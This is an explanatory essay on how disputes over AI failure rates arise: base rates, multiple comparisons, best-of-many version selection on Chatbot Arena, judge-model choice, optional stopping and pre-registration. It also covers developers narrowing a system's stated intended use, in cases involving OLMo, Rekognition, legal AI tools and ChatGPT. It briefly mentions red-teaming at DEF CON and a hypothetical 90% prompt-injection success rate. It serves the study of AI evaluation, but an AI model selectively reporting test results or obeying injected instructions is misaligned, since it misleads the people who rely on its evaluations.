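If *V* is the same for two groups but the base rate *p* differs, they can't also have the same FPR and the same TPR unless the predictions are perfect. ProPublica's figure therefore didn't refute Northpointe's, and Northpointe could not have satisfied every measure by improving its arithmetic. The choice of measure depends on whether one cares more about what a judge can infer from a score or about the risk that a harmless person is labelled dangerous. The base rates were also open to dispute, because they came from police and court records, which miss crimes that never lead to a charge.

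The same argument could arise over an AI developer's filter for abusive accounts. The developer might report that 60% of the accounts it flags in each country are abusive, while a campaign group reports that innocent users are flagged twice as often in one country as in another.

### Publish the counts

Both sides should publish the counts behind their rates, so that a reader can calculate the other fractions. For a test, these are the numbers of right, wrong, unclear and declined answers, and the number of prompts that produced no answer. If a model judged the answers, both sides should also publish the four counts from the hand-labelled sample, separately for each system.

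NewsGuard's *December 2024 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reported false claims in 40.33% of responses, non-responses in 21.67% and debunks in 38%. Its fail rate of 62% combines false claims and non-responses. NewsGuard put 30 prompts to each of ten chatbots, so the counts must be 121, 65 and 114 out of 300. A reader who thinks declining is acceptable can use 121 ÷ 300, or 40%. One who cares only about attempted answers can use 121 ÷ 235, or 51%.

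To put failures in real use into context, a developer would need to give the numbers of messages, conversations and users over the same period, both in total and for the topic in dispute. Companies that treat their traffic as a trade secret could still publish failures as a share of the relevant conversations. In OpenAI's case, it would have helped greatly to also know how many conversations with signs of suicidal intent the company had checked, and in how many of them ChatGPT's response fell short.

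## How do many comparisons produce a false finding?

A reader with a complete set of counts still can't tell how many other sets the tester or developer collected and left out. *Multiple comparisons* means running many tests or trying many versions, so that some striking results appear by chance.

Suppose an outside tester wants to know whether the dosage chatbot gives worse answers to some kinds of user. The tester compares 20 groups, defined by age, region, first language and so on, with the average user, and calls a gap significant if its p-value is below 5%. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, each comparison has a probability *a* = 5% of a false alarm. The chance that *m* independent comparisons all avoid one is (1 − *a*)ᵐ, so:

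chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵐ

If a tester compares 20 groups at the 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The tester could then accurately report a statistically significant result, such as worse advice for users over 70. Comparisons that share data aren't fully independent, which changes the 64%, but the average number of false alarms is still one.

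A developer can also benefit from chance by testing many versions of a model and releasing the one with the lowest measured failure rate. Suppose it trains 27 versions, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and tests each on a different random set of 500 prompts. The standard error of each result is 1.3 percentage points. The lowest of the 27 results will on average be about two standard errors below the true rate, so the developer can release that version with a measured failure rate of a little over 7%.

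| Number of tests or versions | Chance of at least one false alarm at 5% | Average luck of the best version, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 27 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.2 |

The values in the last column grow slowly, and larger tests reduce the standard error. With 50,000 prompts per version, the best result of 27 would beat that version's true rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

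### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers tested many unreleased versions on the site and published only the best score. The researchers collected 5,864 match-ups between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They counted 27 private versions from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits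 its own models to the site.

Singh and colleagues prove that if scores vary by chance at all, the best of several is on average higher than a single score. They and LMArena's operators disagree about how much higher. In the researchers' simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average version, though a summary box in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten versions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators objected that the original plot drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that this width determined the result. In the operators' own simulation, testing 50 versions added about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

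*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, separates luck from real differences between versions. The 11 points come from luck alone, since the simulated versions were identical, while the 50 points also include the benefit of finding a version that people actually prefer. A rough calculation supports the operators on the size of luck's effect. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about six points, so the best score among 50 equal versions should be about 14 points too high.

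The researchers also tested this on LMArena itself by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that this gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Chance would seldom produce a gap that big, so people probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

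LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if customers then get the same model. In April 2025, LMArena's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version to the site separately.

LMArena also points out that the effect of luck shrinks as people cast new votes. This is a good defence of a site that keeps collecting votes, but it doesn't apply to a developer who tests 27 versions once on a fixed set of safety prompts and publishes the lowest failure rate.

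The site, now called Arena, has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on September 18, 2025 it began marking the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. The site had originally planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. It also now shows the range of ranks each model could hold given the margins of error, which would have made the tie between the identical copies obvious.

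But Arena's current policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions in private, with no stated limit, and withdraw them before the test is complete. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit developers to perhaps three versions at a time. Readers can't see how many versions a developer tried, although the new votes should remove most of the luck.

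### Choosing the model that labels the data

Some comparisons are easy to overlook, such as trying several AI judges or several wordings of the judge's instructions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far these choices can change a research conclusion. They had 18 models label texts that people had already labelled, across 37 social science tasks such as deciding whether a tweet presents content moderation as a problem. They used at least five prompts for each task and collected 13 million labels.

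The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as tweets that mention Trump and tweets that don't. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels, which they treated as correct, and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

| What someone might want to show | Share of hypotheses where at least one combination would do it |
|---|---|
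| A significant difference where there was none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where there was one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

A campaigner trying to show that a chatbot was biased and a developer trying to show that it wasn't could therefore both have a good chance of finding a judge whose results supported their claim. But these figures depend on having about 90 combinations to choose from, including some very small models that few experts would defend using. With only the seven best models, the first two rates fall to 69.7% and 68.1%.

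People can also get the wrong answer without trying to. A single combination led to an incorrect conclusion about 31% of the time with the best models and 50% with the smallest. Labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, when chance alone should produce one in about 5%. The false-alarm formula understates the problem because the models' labelling errors can differ systematically between groups.

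Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong whenever the p-value crosses 5%, even if it only moves from 4.9% to 5.1%. Errors were most common near that line but remained frequent well away from it. The models in the study are old by now, and current ones may do better.

### Stopping at a convenient moment

*Optional stopping* means deciding when to end a test by looking at the results so far. A tester might compare two groups of users after every batch of prompts and stop as soon as the p-value falls below 5%. If there is no real difference, checking ten times at even intervals gives a 19% chance of a false alarm, and checking 100 times gives a 37% chance. A tester who could keep adding prompts forever would be certain to find a "significant" difference eventually.

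A developer can also produce a false finding by repeating a test until the model passes. A model with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of completing a 299-prompt test without a failure. But if the developer blames every failed batch on a faulty set-up and starts again, the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is 40%.

Stopping a test early, while there are no failures, misleads people only if the developer leaves out the ceiling on the failure rate or discards earlier failures. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing 100 prompts in a row, so a developer who stops there can often announce "no failures". But the rule of three puts the ceiling after 100 clean prompts at 3%, which is above the true rate of 1%.

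### What the corrections cost in missed flaws

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With a 5% threshold and 20 groups, a tester would count a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even if the comparisons overlap.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes the tester miss more real flaws. If an ordinary test would detect a certain gap 80% of the time, the corrected test would detect it only about 41% of the time. The tester would need 1.9 times as many prompts to get back to 80%, or about three times as many with 1,000 comparisons.

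When a developer checks its own model for bias, the same correction can make the model look less biased than it is. With 20 groups and no extra prompts, the developer would miss that gap 59% of the time and could then report finding no significant differences. It should also say how large a gap its test could reliably have detected.

A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of reported findings that are false. The standard procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with *k* × 5% ÷ *m*. The tester accepts every finding up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

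Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.9% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%. The first five thresholds are 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75%, 1% and 1.25%, so the tester accepts four findings. With the Bonferroni correction, the tester would accept only one.

If the comparisons are independent, at most 5% of the accepted findings will be false on average. An engineer with a list of 100 suspected flaws can probably tolerate five false ones, but a journalist who bases a headline on a single item from that list has much less protection against reporting a false finding.

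Neither method corrects a biased AI judge. Baumann and colleagues tested statistical corrections that combine the models' labels with a sample of human labels. These lowered the false alarm rate to about the intended 5%, but increased the share of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points.

### A test that either side can check at any time

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that remains valid however often someone looks at the results. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that a system treats two groups differently. If the system is fair, no betting strategy has an expected profit, so a large fortune is evidence of unfairness.

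To apply this to the dosage chatbot, a tester could draw one random question from group A and one from group B in each round. Let *Y* be 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. The tester suspects that group A gets worse answers and stakes a fraction *λ* of the money on it:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + *λ*(*Y*ᴬ − *Y*ᴮ)]

With *λ* = 0.5, five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Answer to A | Answer to B | Multiply by | Wealth |
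|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad | Good | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Good | Good | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Bad | Good | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | Good | Bad | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | Bad | Good | 1.5 | 1.69 |

The tester reports a difference if the wealth ever reaches 1/*a*, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. If the chatbot fails both groups equally often, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, even if the test goes on forever. Nine wins and one loss would bring the wealth to 19.2, and a tenth win would be enough to report a difference. The tester can change *λ* between rounds but must set it before seeing the next answers. Chugg and colleagues use a formula that adjusts it automatically.

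If the true failure rates were 30% for group A and 10% for group B, the wealth would reach 20 after about 50 rounds on average. Because the test can be stopped at any time, it is somewhat weaker at any particular time than a test planned for that time. The wealth would reach 20 within 60 rounds about three times in four, whereas a conventional one-sided test planned for exactly 60 pairs would detect the difference nearly nine times in ten.

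Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated conventional tests on credit, census and health insurance data. Without a correction, the conventional tests were occasionally faster than betting, but only with a very high false-alarm rate. With a Bonferroni-style correction for each look, they were generally slower.

Betting doesn't remove the need to correct for the number of groups. A tester who makes 20 separate bets should wait for one of them to reach 400 instead of 20, which takes about twice as many rounds because wealth grows by multiplication. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) extends the approach to several streams of data. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) applies it to testing whether a model's behaviour has changed, which could help when a tester suspects that a developer has quietly altered a product.

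### Search first, then confirm

These corrections are needed for claims about rates or differences between groups, because a wide enough search will find apparent effects even when none exist. An outside tester could still object to all of them, because looking for flaws requires searching widely, and a strict penalty for trying 1,000 kinds of prompt would favour testers who tried only three. That objection is good for claims that a flaw exists, since a transcript is just as authentic if it took 1,000 attempts to get.

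The tester can satisfy both concerns by searching freely, then committing to a single analysis and testing the most interesting finding on new prompts. If the chatbot treats everyone alike, this second test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, whether the search covered 20 groups or 20,000. A developer can also choose the best of its 27 versions and test it on 500 new prompts. It would then publish a failure rate of around 10%, instead of the 7% it got by luck.

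Confirmation requires more prompts and gives the tester a second chance to miss a real flaw. If each stage detects a gap 80% of the time, only 64% of such gaps will pass both. The tester can reduce this loss by using a looser threshold in the search, where a false alarm leads only to a follow-up test. A real gap will also tend to look smaller the second time, because the tester was more likely to select gaps that random variation had exaggerated. The developer shouldn't treat that shrinkage as evidence that the tester was dishonest.

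In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose confirming a result on the next suitable model to be released, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-generated. In the other, models judged which of two days' food had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food. In a further preregistered test, six of seven false results disappeared.

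Luck may explain much of the food result. Thomas and colleagues used 100 pairs of days and counted 53% or more in the desired direction as a false result. A fair coin would land heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so a result due only to luck would fail to repeat about 69% of the time, which is still a good reason to repeat it.

Waiting for the next model makes sense when the model is used only as a judge, but it would be a poor way to confirm a flaw in a particular chatbot, since the developer may have fixed the flaw in the next version. The tester needs to try new prompts on the same version, which may no longer be available if the developer replaced it after receiving the report. A developer who wants to dispute the finding could keep the old version available to the tester until the second test is done.

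## Can a developer remove a flaw by redefining the intended use?

A failure may not count as a flaw even if a tester has confirmed it on new prompts, because a flaw is behaviour outside the developer's stated intent and scope. A developer can therefore win a dispute by rewriting the statement of intent and scope, without changing the model. A tester can also win unfairly, by holding the developer to a promise the statement doesn't contain.

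### Intent and scope

Cattell and colleagues define *intent* as a system's stated purpose, goals and intended uses, including who it is for and how well it should perform. They define *scope* as the boundary of its intended operation, including what the system should and shouldn't do and its known limitations. One of their examples of intent is that an image generator should produce pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. An example of scope is a notice that a malware detector has a known weakness its developer doesn't plan to fix.

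Under Cattell and colleagues' procedure, the developer may reject a report because the behaviour is out of scope or because it is what the developer intended. The tester can then appeal to an independent panel. Cattell and colleagues write that the main purpose of scope is to exclude known problems that the developer cannot or does not intend to fix in the next year. This avoids redundant reports, but it also lets a developer keep a problem off the list of flaws by declining to work on it, provided that the developer admits the problem publicly.

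The imaginary dosage chatbot gives 995 dangerous answers a day. Its developer could respond to a report of this in four ways that leave the model as it is:

| What the developer does | How it might look for the dosage chatbot |
|---|---|
| Narrows the statement after the report | Adds "not for questions about medicines" to the model card |
| Relies on a restriction that few users see | Points to a clause in the terms of service |
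| Recommends a setting that isn't the default | Says that anyone with a medical question should switch on "strict mode" |
| Calls the use misuse | Says that users who pressed for agreement broke the rules |

After any of these, the developer could report no recognised flaws in dosage advice. The figure of 995 would fall only if people stopped asking, switched on the setting or got a refusal instead of an answer.

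### Legal advice at DEF CON

The model card that hackers received at DEF CON in 2024 presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model. McGregor and colleagues explain that the event's organisers deliberately made the card's claims unachievable, to give people something to refute. A participant they call the "policy researcher" noticed that such a broad claim could cover legal advice, and showed that OLMo readily gave it and that some of its answers were wrong or made up. The Allen Institute had already disclaimed legal advice in other documentation, which the participants had not seen. The panel added a disclaimer about legal advice to the model card.

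There is a good case that this was useful disclosure. The panel was paying people to find where the documentation needed correcting, so changing the card amounted to agreeing with the report. A company choosing a model for a legal product would now find the warning in an obvious place. The organisers also published the changes to the card, so anyone can see what it used to claim. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new wording makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the two incidents in which lawyers filed made-up precedents.

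Editing the model card did not change OLMo's answers, but someone who filed the same report a day later would have been reporting out-of-scope behaviour. The researchers' argument depends heavily on the word "responsible", because a lawyer who doesn't check whether a precedent exists may not read a model card either. The researchers didn't measure how many users saw the new wording or acted on it, so the reduction in harm is a prediction.

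Both readings seem right to me as descriptions of the same edit, and they differ over what should happen next.

McGregor and colleagues recommend that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should prohibit that use and tune the model to refuse it. Testers can then count how often the model still answers legal questions. If the developer changes only the card, the original report should stay on record as a confirmed flaw under the old wording, with the date of the change.

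### Amazon's confidence threshold

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, by comparing photos of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The ACLU reported that Rekognition falsely matched 28 members, or 5.2%. Rekognition gives each possible match a confidence score and omits matches that score below a threshold the customer sets. The ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80%.

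Amazon replied that this was the wrong setting. A spokesperson quoted in Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) said that a confidence threshold of 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that Amazon guided police to use at least 95%. A day later Amazon recommended 99% in a blog post excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). The ACLU (2018) pointed out that a 2017 blog post by Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had shown people how to search arrest photos at 85%.

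Amazon was right that a higher threshold produces fewer false matches, and the ACLU correctly reported what a customer would get with the default settings. Running the same photos at 80%, 95% and 99% would have shown how much the threshold changed the results.

The argument resumed in January 2019, after researchers at the MIT Media Lab reported that Rekognition made more errors when classifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, objected in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that classifying a face is a different task from matching it to a person, and that the researchers had used an outdated version. AWS had compared photos from parliamentary websites with a million other images and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. The distinction between the tasks is sound, since an error rate for gender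 doesn't give a rate of false matches. But AWS didn't say how many parliamentary photos it used, so readers can't use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the false-match rate. It also didn't say how many true matches the 99% threshold would miss.

Menegus's *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined* reported that the only police client Amazon had acknowledged, the Washington County sheriff's office, did not follow the advice. The office said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*, so it was using neither 80% nor 99%. Its system showed officers the five closest faces, however poor the match. If the ACLU had searched that way for 535 people who weren't in the database, it would have got 2,675 wrong faces.

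A list of five candidates does not identify a suspect, and Amazon defended the practice by saying that officers reviewed every lead. *About-Face*, a timeline from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, records that Amazon later returned to recommending a 99% threshold for police identifications. A developer who objects that a test used the wrong setting should be able to show that customers use the right one, but Amazon had helped design a system that did not use it.

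### Thomson Reuters and the wrong product

In May 2024, Stanford researchers reported how well AI tools for lawyers answered questions about primary law, meaning statutes and court decisions. They tested a LexisNexis product and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that draws only on a library of guides, templates and checklists. Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* reports that the LexisNexis tool was accurate 65% of the time, while the Thomson Reuters tool was accurate 19% of the time and incomplete more than 60%.

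Thomson Reuters replied in *AI on Trial* that it had not built the tool for primary law and had designed it to decline unrelated questions. This is a strong objection to the 19% accuracy figure, because many of the incomplete answers may have been the tool working as intended. It is a weaker defence of the wrong answers. Up to 21% of responses were neither accurate nor incomplete, and if those questions were outside the tool's purpose, it should have declined them too.

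The researchers tested the wrong product after Thomson Reuters, by their account, refused several requests for access to the right one, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research (LawNext, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates*, 2024). Thomson Reuters says it provided access in the days before publication, after seeing the study. Both accounts could be true. The researchers could still have left Thomson Reuters out until they had the right tool, which would have avoided the mismatched comparison that LexisNexis soon advertised. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* put its accuracy at more than three times its rival's.

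The researchers then tested the Westlaw tool, which was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time. This narrowed LexisNexis's lead, leaving its tool about one and a half times as accurate. Thomson Reuters had been right that the first test understated what its products could do, but the product it recommended still gave a false or unsupported answer to a third of the questions.

Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) quotes Thomson Reuters's next reply, a claim of roughly 90% accuracy in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". Stanford's 42% and this 90% could both be correct. If the tool got 42% of Stanford-style questions right and made no mistakes on any others, it would be 90% accurate overall when Stanford-style questions made up about 17% of its use. If they made up more than that, or if the tool also made mistakes on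 other questions, 90% would be too high by Stanford's standard. Only Thomson Reuters knows the mix of questions, and it could settle much of this by publishing the mix and its grading rules.

In LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters also called for researchers to establish benchmarks and definitions in partnership with the industry. Lawyers and developers know which questions are realistic, but a developer that could veto the definition of a hallucination would control its own measured failure rate.

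### OpenAI's misuse defence

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In their complaint, they called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In a November filing, OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product and cited usage policies that "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

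A rule about what users may do doesn't describe how the model should respond when they break it. If breaking the rules put a conversation out of scope, no chatbot could be at fault for helping GAO's investigators to plan a bombing. OpenAI does have intentions for conversations about suicide, since it trains ChatGPT to handle them and has published the share of responses that meet its standard. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". OpenAI was describing its systems in general, not admitting anything about Adam's conversations.

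A report can legitimately label some failures as misuse. Failures that occur when users work hard to get around a safeguard are poor evidence of what happens to users who don't, so the report should give the two rates separately. It should still count the misuse failures and state the conditions under which they occurred.

The family's numbers also need careful interpretation. According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring flagged Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a mention could be encouragement or a helpline number. The first is more relevant to the misuse defence, because it would mean OpenAI's own system detected the prohibited use while it was happening.

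The wider litigation was continuing in December 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible. Whether a court accepts the defence will depend partly on how foreseeable the use was, which is a separate question from whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

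### When testers read too much into a claim

Developers who make broad claims invite broad readings. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* notes that legal research companies promised "hallucination-free" citations without defining the term. A company could have meant only that the cases its tool cites exist, while a customer could reasonably have expected them to support the answer as well. *Hallucination‐Free* (Magesh, 2025) points out that leaving the word undefined obscures which risks the tools reduce. A tester can fairly use the customer's reading but should say so, because a tool may cite only real cases and still cite some that don't support its answers.

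Reading a developer's claim literally is sometimes unreasonable. Cattell and colleagues give the example of an image generator whose developer claims that it shows professions with the same demographic mix as US workers in those professions. If half the workers in a profession are women and a tester gets 54 women in 100 images, the generator has strictly missed its target by four percentage points. But the standard error is five points, so a perfectly accurate generator would often miss by as much. The developer should have stated a margin of error, and the tester should not report a flaw.

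Testers can also report something the developer has plainly disclaimed. One of Cattell and colleagues' sample notices warns that a model has no protections and that *prompt injections*, instructions hidden in the text a model reads, are out of scope. If a tester then reports a 90% success rate for prompt injections, the result is real and may be useful to anyone thinking of connecting that model to their email, but it doesn't show that the developer broke a promise. The tester would have a much better case if the developer's sales staff were recommending the model for email.

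### How clearly developers describe intended use

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers often describe a product's purpose better than its performance. The paper examined 39 forms that companies had completed for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments that buy AI systems, and scored them from 1 to 3 on several topics. Intended use and its limits scored highest, with 16 forms getting full marks. On performance, 21 forms gave no results, although 18 of them named a measure.

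A city could therefore often tell whether a reported failure fell within a product's purpose, but not whether the product failed more often than the company expected. Some of the limits were also vague. Asked when its system might perform poorly, one company answered that results "totally depend on the use case". Many of these products do a single job, such as helping to process building permits, and a useful statement of purpose is harder to write for a general chatbot.

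Khuu and colleagues tried to work out what OpenAI had promised in its system card for GPT-5, a document that covers both the model and its safeguards. They found 74 claims and traced them to 22 requirements, which they had to infer because the card didn't state them as such. Of the 74 claims, 29 supported the requirement that GPT-5 have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. Only one supported the requirement of fairness, and it consisted of results from a single benchmark, with no definition of "fair".

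On emotional dependence, the card described plans for future research instead of a measurable behaviour. If a tester found that GPT-5 encouraged lonely users to rely on it, neither the tester nor OpenAI could use the card to show whether this was a flaw. The researchers worded the 22 requirements themselves, and other readers might have drawn up a different list. An adjudicator would face the same problem, because they would also have to draw up a list before ruling on a report.

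### Lists of permitted and forbidden uses

One remedy is to decide in advance whether unlisted uses are allowed. On a *forbidden-use list* (or denylist), the developer names the uses it rules out and allows the rest. On a *permitted-use list* (or allowlist), it names the uses it supports and rules out the rest. If legal advice isn't listed, bad legal advice counts as a flaw under a forbidden-use list but not under a permitted-use list.

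OLMo's card worked like a forbidden-use list, since it began with all common uses and the panel removed legal advice after the report. This approach is weak because somebody has to find each dangerous use first, possibly by being harmed. McGregor and colleagues note that safety engineers usually do the reverse, gathering evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A permitted-use list fits that practice and gives testers a definite set of claims to check.

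A permitted list would also let a company approve only three well-tested uses, sell the chatbot to everyone and reject reports about anything else. McGregor and colleagues think combining the two lists is probably best. The combination would work better if advertised uses counted as permitted, so that a company couldn't promote a use on its website and disclaim it in the model card. An adjudicator should also judge each report by the wording in force when the failure happened.

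### The common-use clause

Cattell and colleagues propose another remedy for general-purpose models, a "common use" clause in the model card. A purpose would come into scope once a certain share of users or number of deployments relied on the model for it, whatever the developer first intended. The developer would check for new common uses every three or six months. Cattell and colleagues leave the threshold open, but it matters a great deal because a high one could keep widespread uses out of scope.

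Suppose the dosage chatbot's developer has excluded questions about medicines from the intended use. Each day, 20 million people send the chatbot 100 million messages, and 500,000 of those people ask one dosage question each. Over a month, 60 million people use the chatbot, and 9 million of them ask about a dose at least once. Users ask 150,000 leading questions a month.

| Use and measure | Share | In scope at 1%? | In scope at 5%? |
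|---|---|---|---|
| Dosage questions, share of messages | 0.5% | No | No |
| Dosage questions, share of daily users | 2.5% | Yes | No |
| Dosage questions, share of monthly users | 15% | Yes | Yes |
| Leading dosage questions, share of monthly users | at most 0.25% | No | No |

A developer who wanted to keep dosage advice out of scope could count messages, while a tester who wanted it in scope could count monthly users. The developer could also divide the use into smaller ones, as the last row shows. Leading questions cause half of the dangerous answers, but as a separate use they would never reach either threshold. The clause therefore needs to specify the measure, the period and how broadly it defines a "use", as well as the percentage.

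A percentage threshold can also exclude a very large number of people. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent would fall well short of a 1% threshold, even though it came to about 1.2 million people and would pass a threshold of one million. In Cattell and colleagues' procedure for uses outside the stated intent, the panel assesses the severity of the harm only after deciding that the use is common. For deadly failures, it would make more sense to consider severity first.

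If dosage questions became common just after a six-monthly review, the chatbot would give about 181,000 dangerous answers before the next one.

The developer usually holds the records needed to apply the clause, and it has an incentive to find that a troublesome use is rare. Its software for sorting messages by topic may also overcount or undercount that use. Outsiders can check the larger figures with a survey. If 150 of 1,000 randomly chosen monthly users said they had asked about a dose, the 95% interval would be about 13% to 17%, enough to show that the share exceeds a 5% threshold if people remembered correctly. The same survey would find only two or three people who had asked leading questions.

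Cattell and colleagues suggest that a coalition of developers or an independent body could eventually keep a shared, numbered list of common uses, so each company wouldn't have to define its own. This would be particularly helpful for models like OLMo, which anyone can download and run privately, because the Allen Institute can't count how many people ask those copies for legal advice.

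## What does registering a test in advance prevent?

A developer can rewrite its statement of intended use after a report arrives, and a tester can change the prompts, the judge or the denominator after seeing the answers. *Pre-registration* is meant to expose both. Each party deposits a dated plan with a registry, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, before seeing the results. Readers can then compare the plan with what the party published. A party may still depart from its plan if it says so and explains why.

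### What the tester fixes

Suppose the dosage chatbot's developer says that at most 0.2% of dosage questions get a dangerous answer, and an outside tester thinks the true rate is higher. The tester's plan might contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | More than 0.2% of dosage questions get a dangerous answer |
| Prompt source | 5,000 questions, chosen at random from an agreed pool |
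| Model version | Free web version, labelled 3.2 |
| Settings | All defaults, with web search available |
| Tries | One per question, each in a new conversation |
| Judge | Two pharmacists, with a third to break ties |
| Denominator | All questions asked, including any the chatbot declines |
| Exclusions | Only answers lost to a network fault, after one retry |
| Threshold | 16 or more dangerous answers |
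| Stopping rule | Stop after 5,000 questions, whatever the results |

The threshold follows from the developer's claim. At a true rate of 0.2%, 5,000 independent questions would produce ten dangerous answers on average, and 16 or more about 5% of the time. The count would reach the threshold about 98% of the time at a true rate of 0.5%, but only about 43% of the time at 0.3%, so a result of 15 wouldn't show that the developer was right. Kaur recommends registering the rate that a test is designed to detect, together with the kinds of harm, the sampling method and the decision rule.

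Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for recording the exact model version and date of access, the exact wording of every prompt, and the instructions for any AI judge. Thomas and colleagues' template also covers unusable answers. In their experiment, they retried once when an answer was unusable before dropping it, and they abandoned a model if more than half of its answers were unusable.

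Excluding answers can reverse a result. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) registered a test that asked six models for the same medical help, once as a patient and once as a doctor. The main analysis scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much important information it left out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 appeared to give doctors worse answers than patients, by 0.52 points. However, 17 of its answers to doctors and one of its answers to patients were blank, and each blank scored the maximum of 4. Without the blanks, its answers to patients were worse, by 0.41 points.

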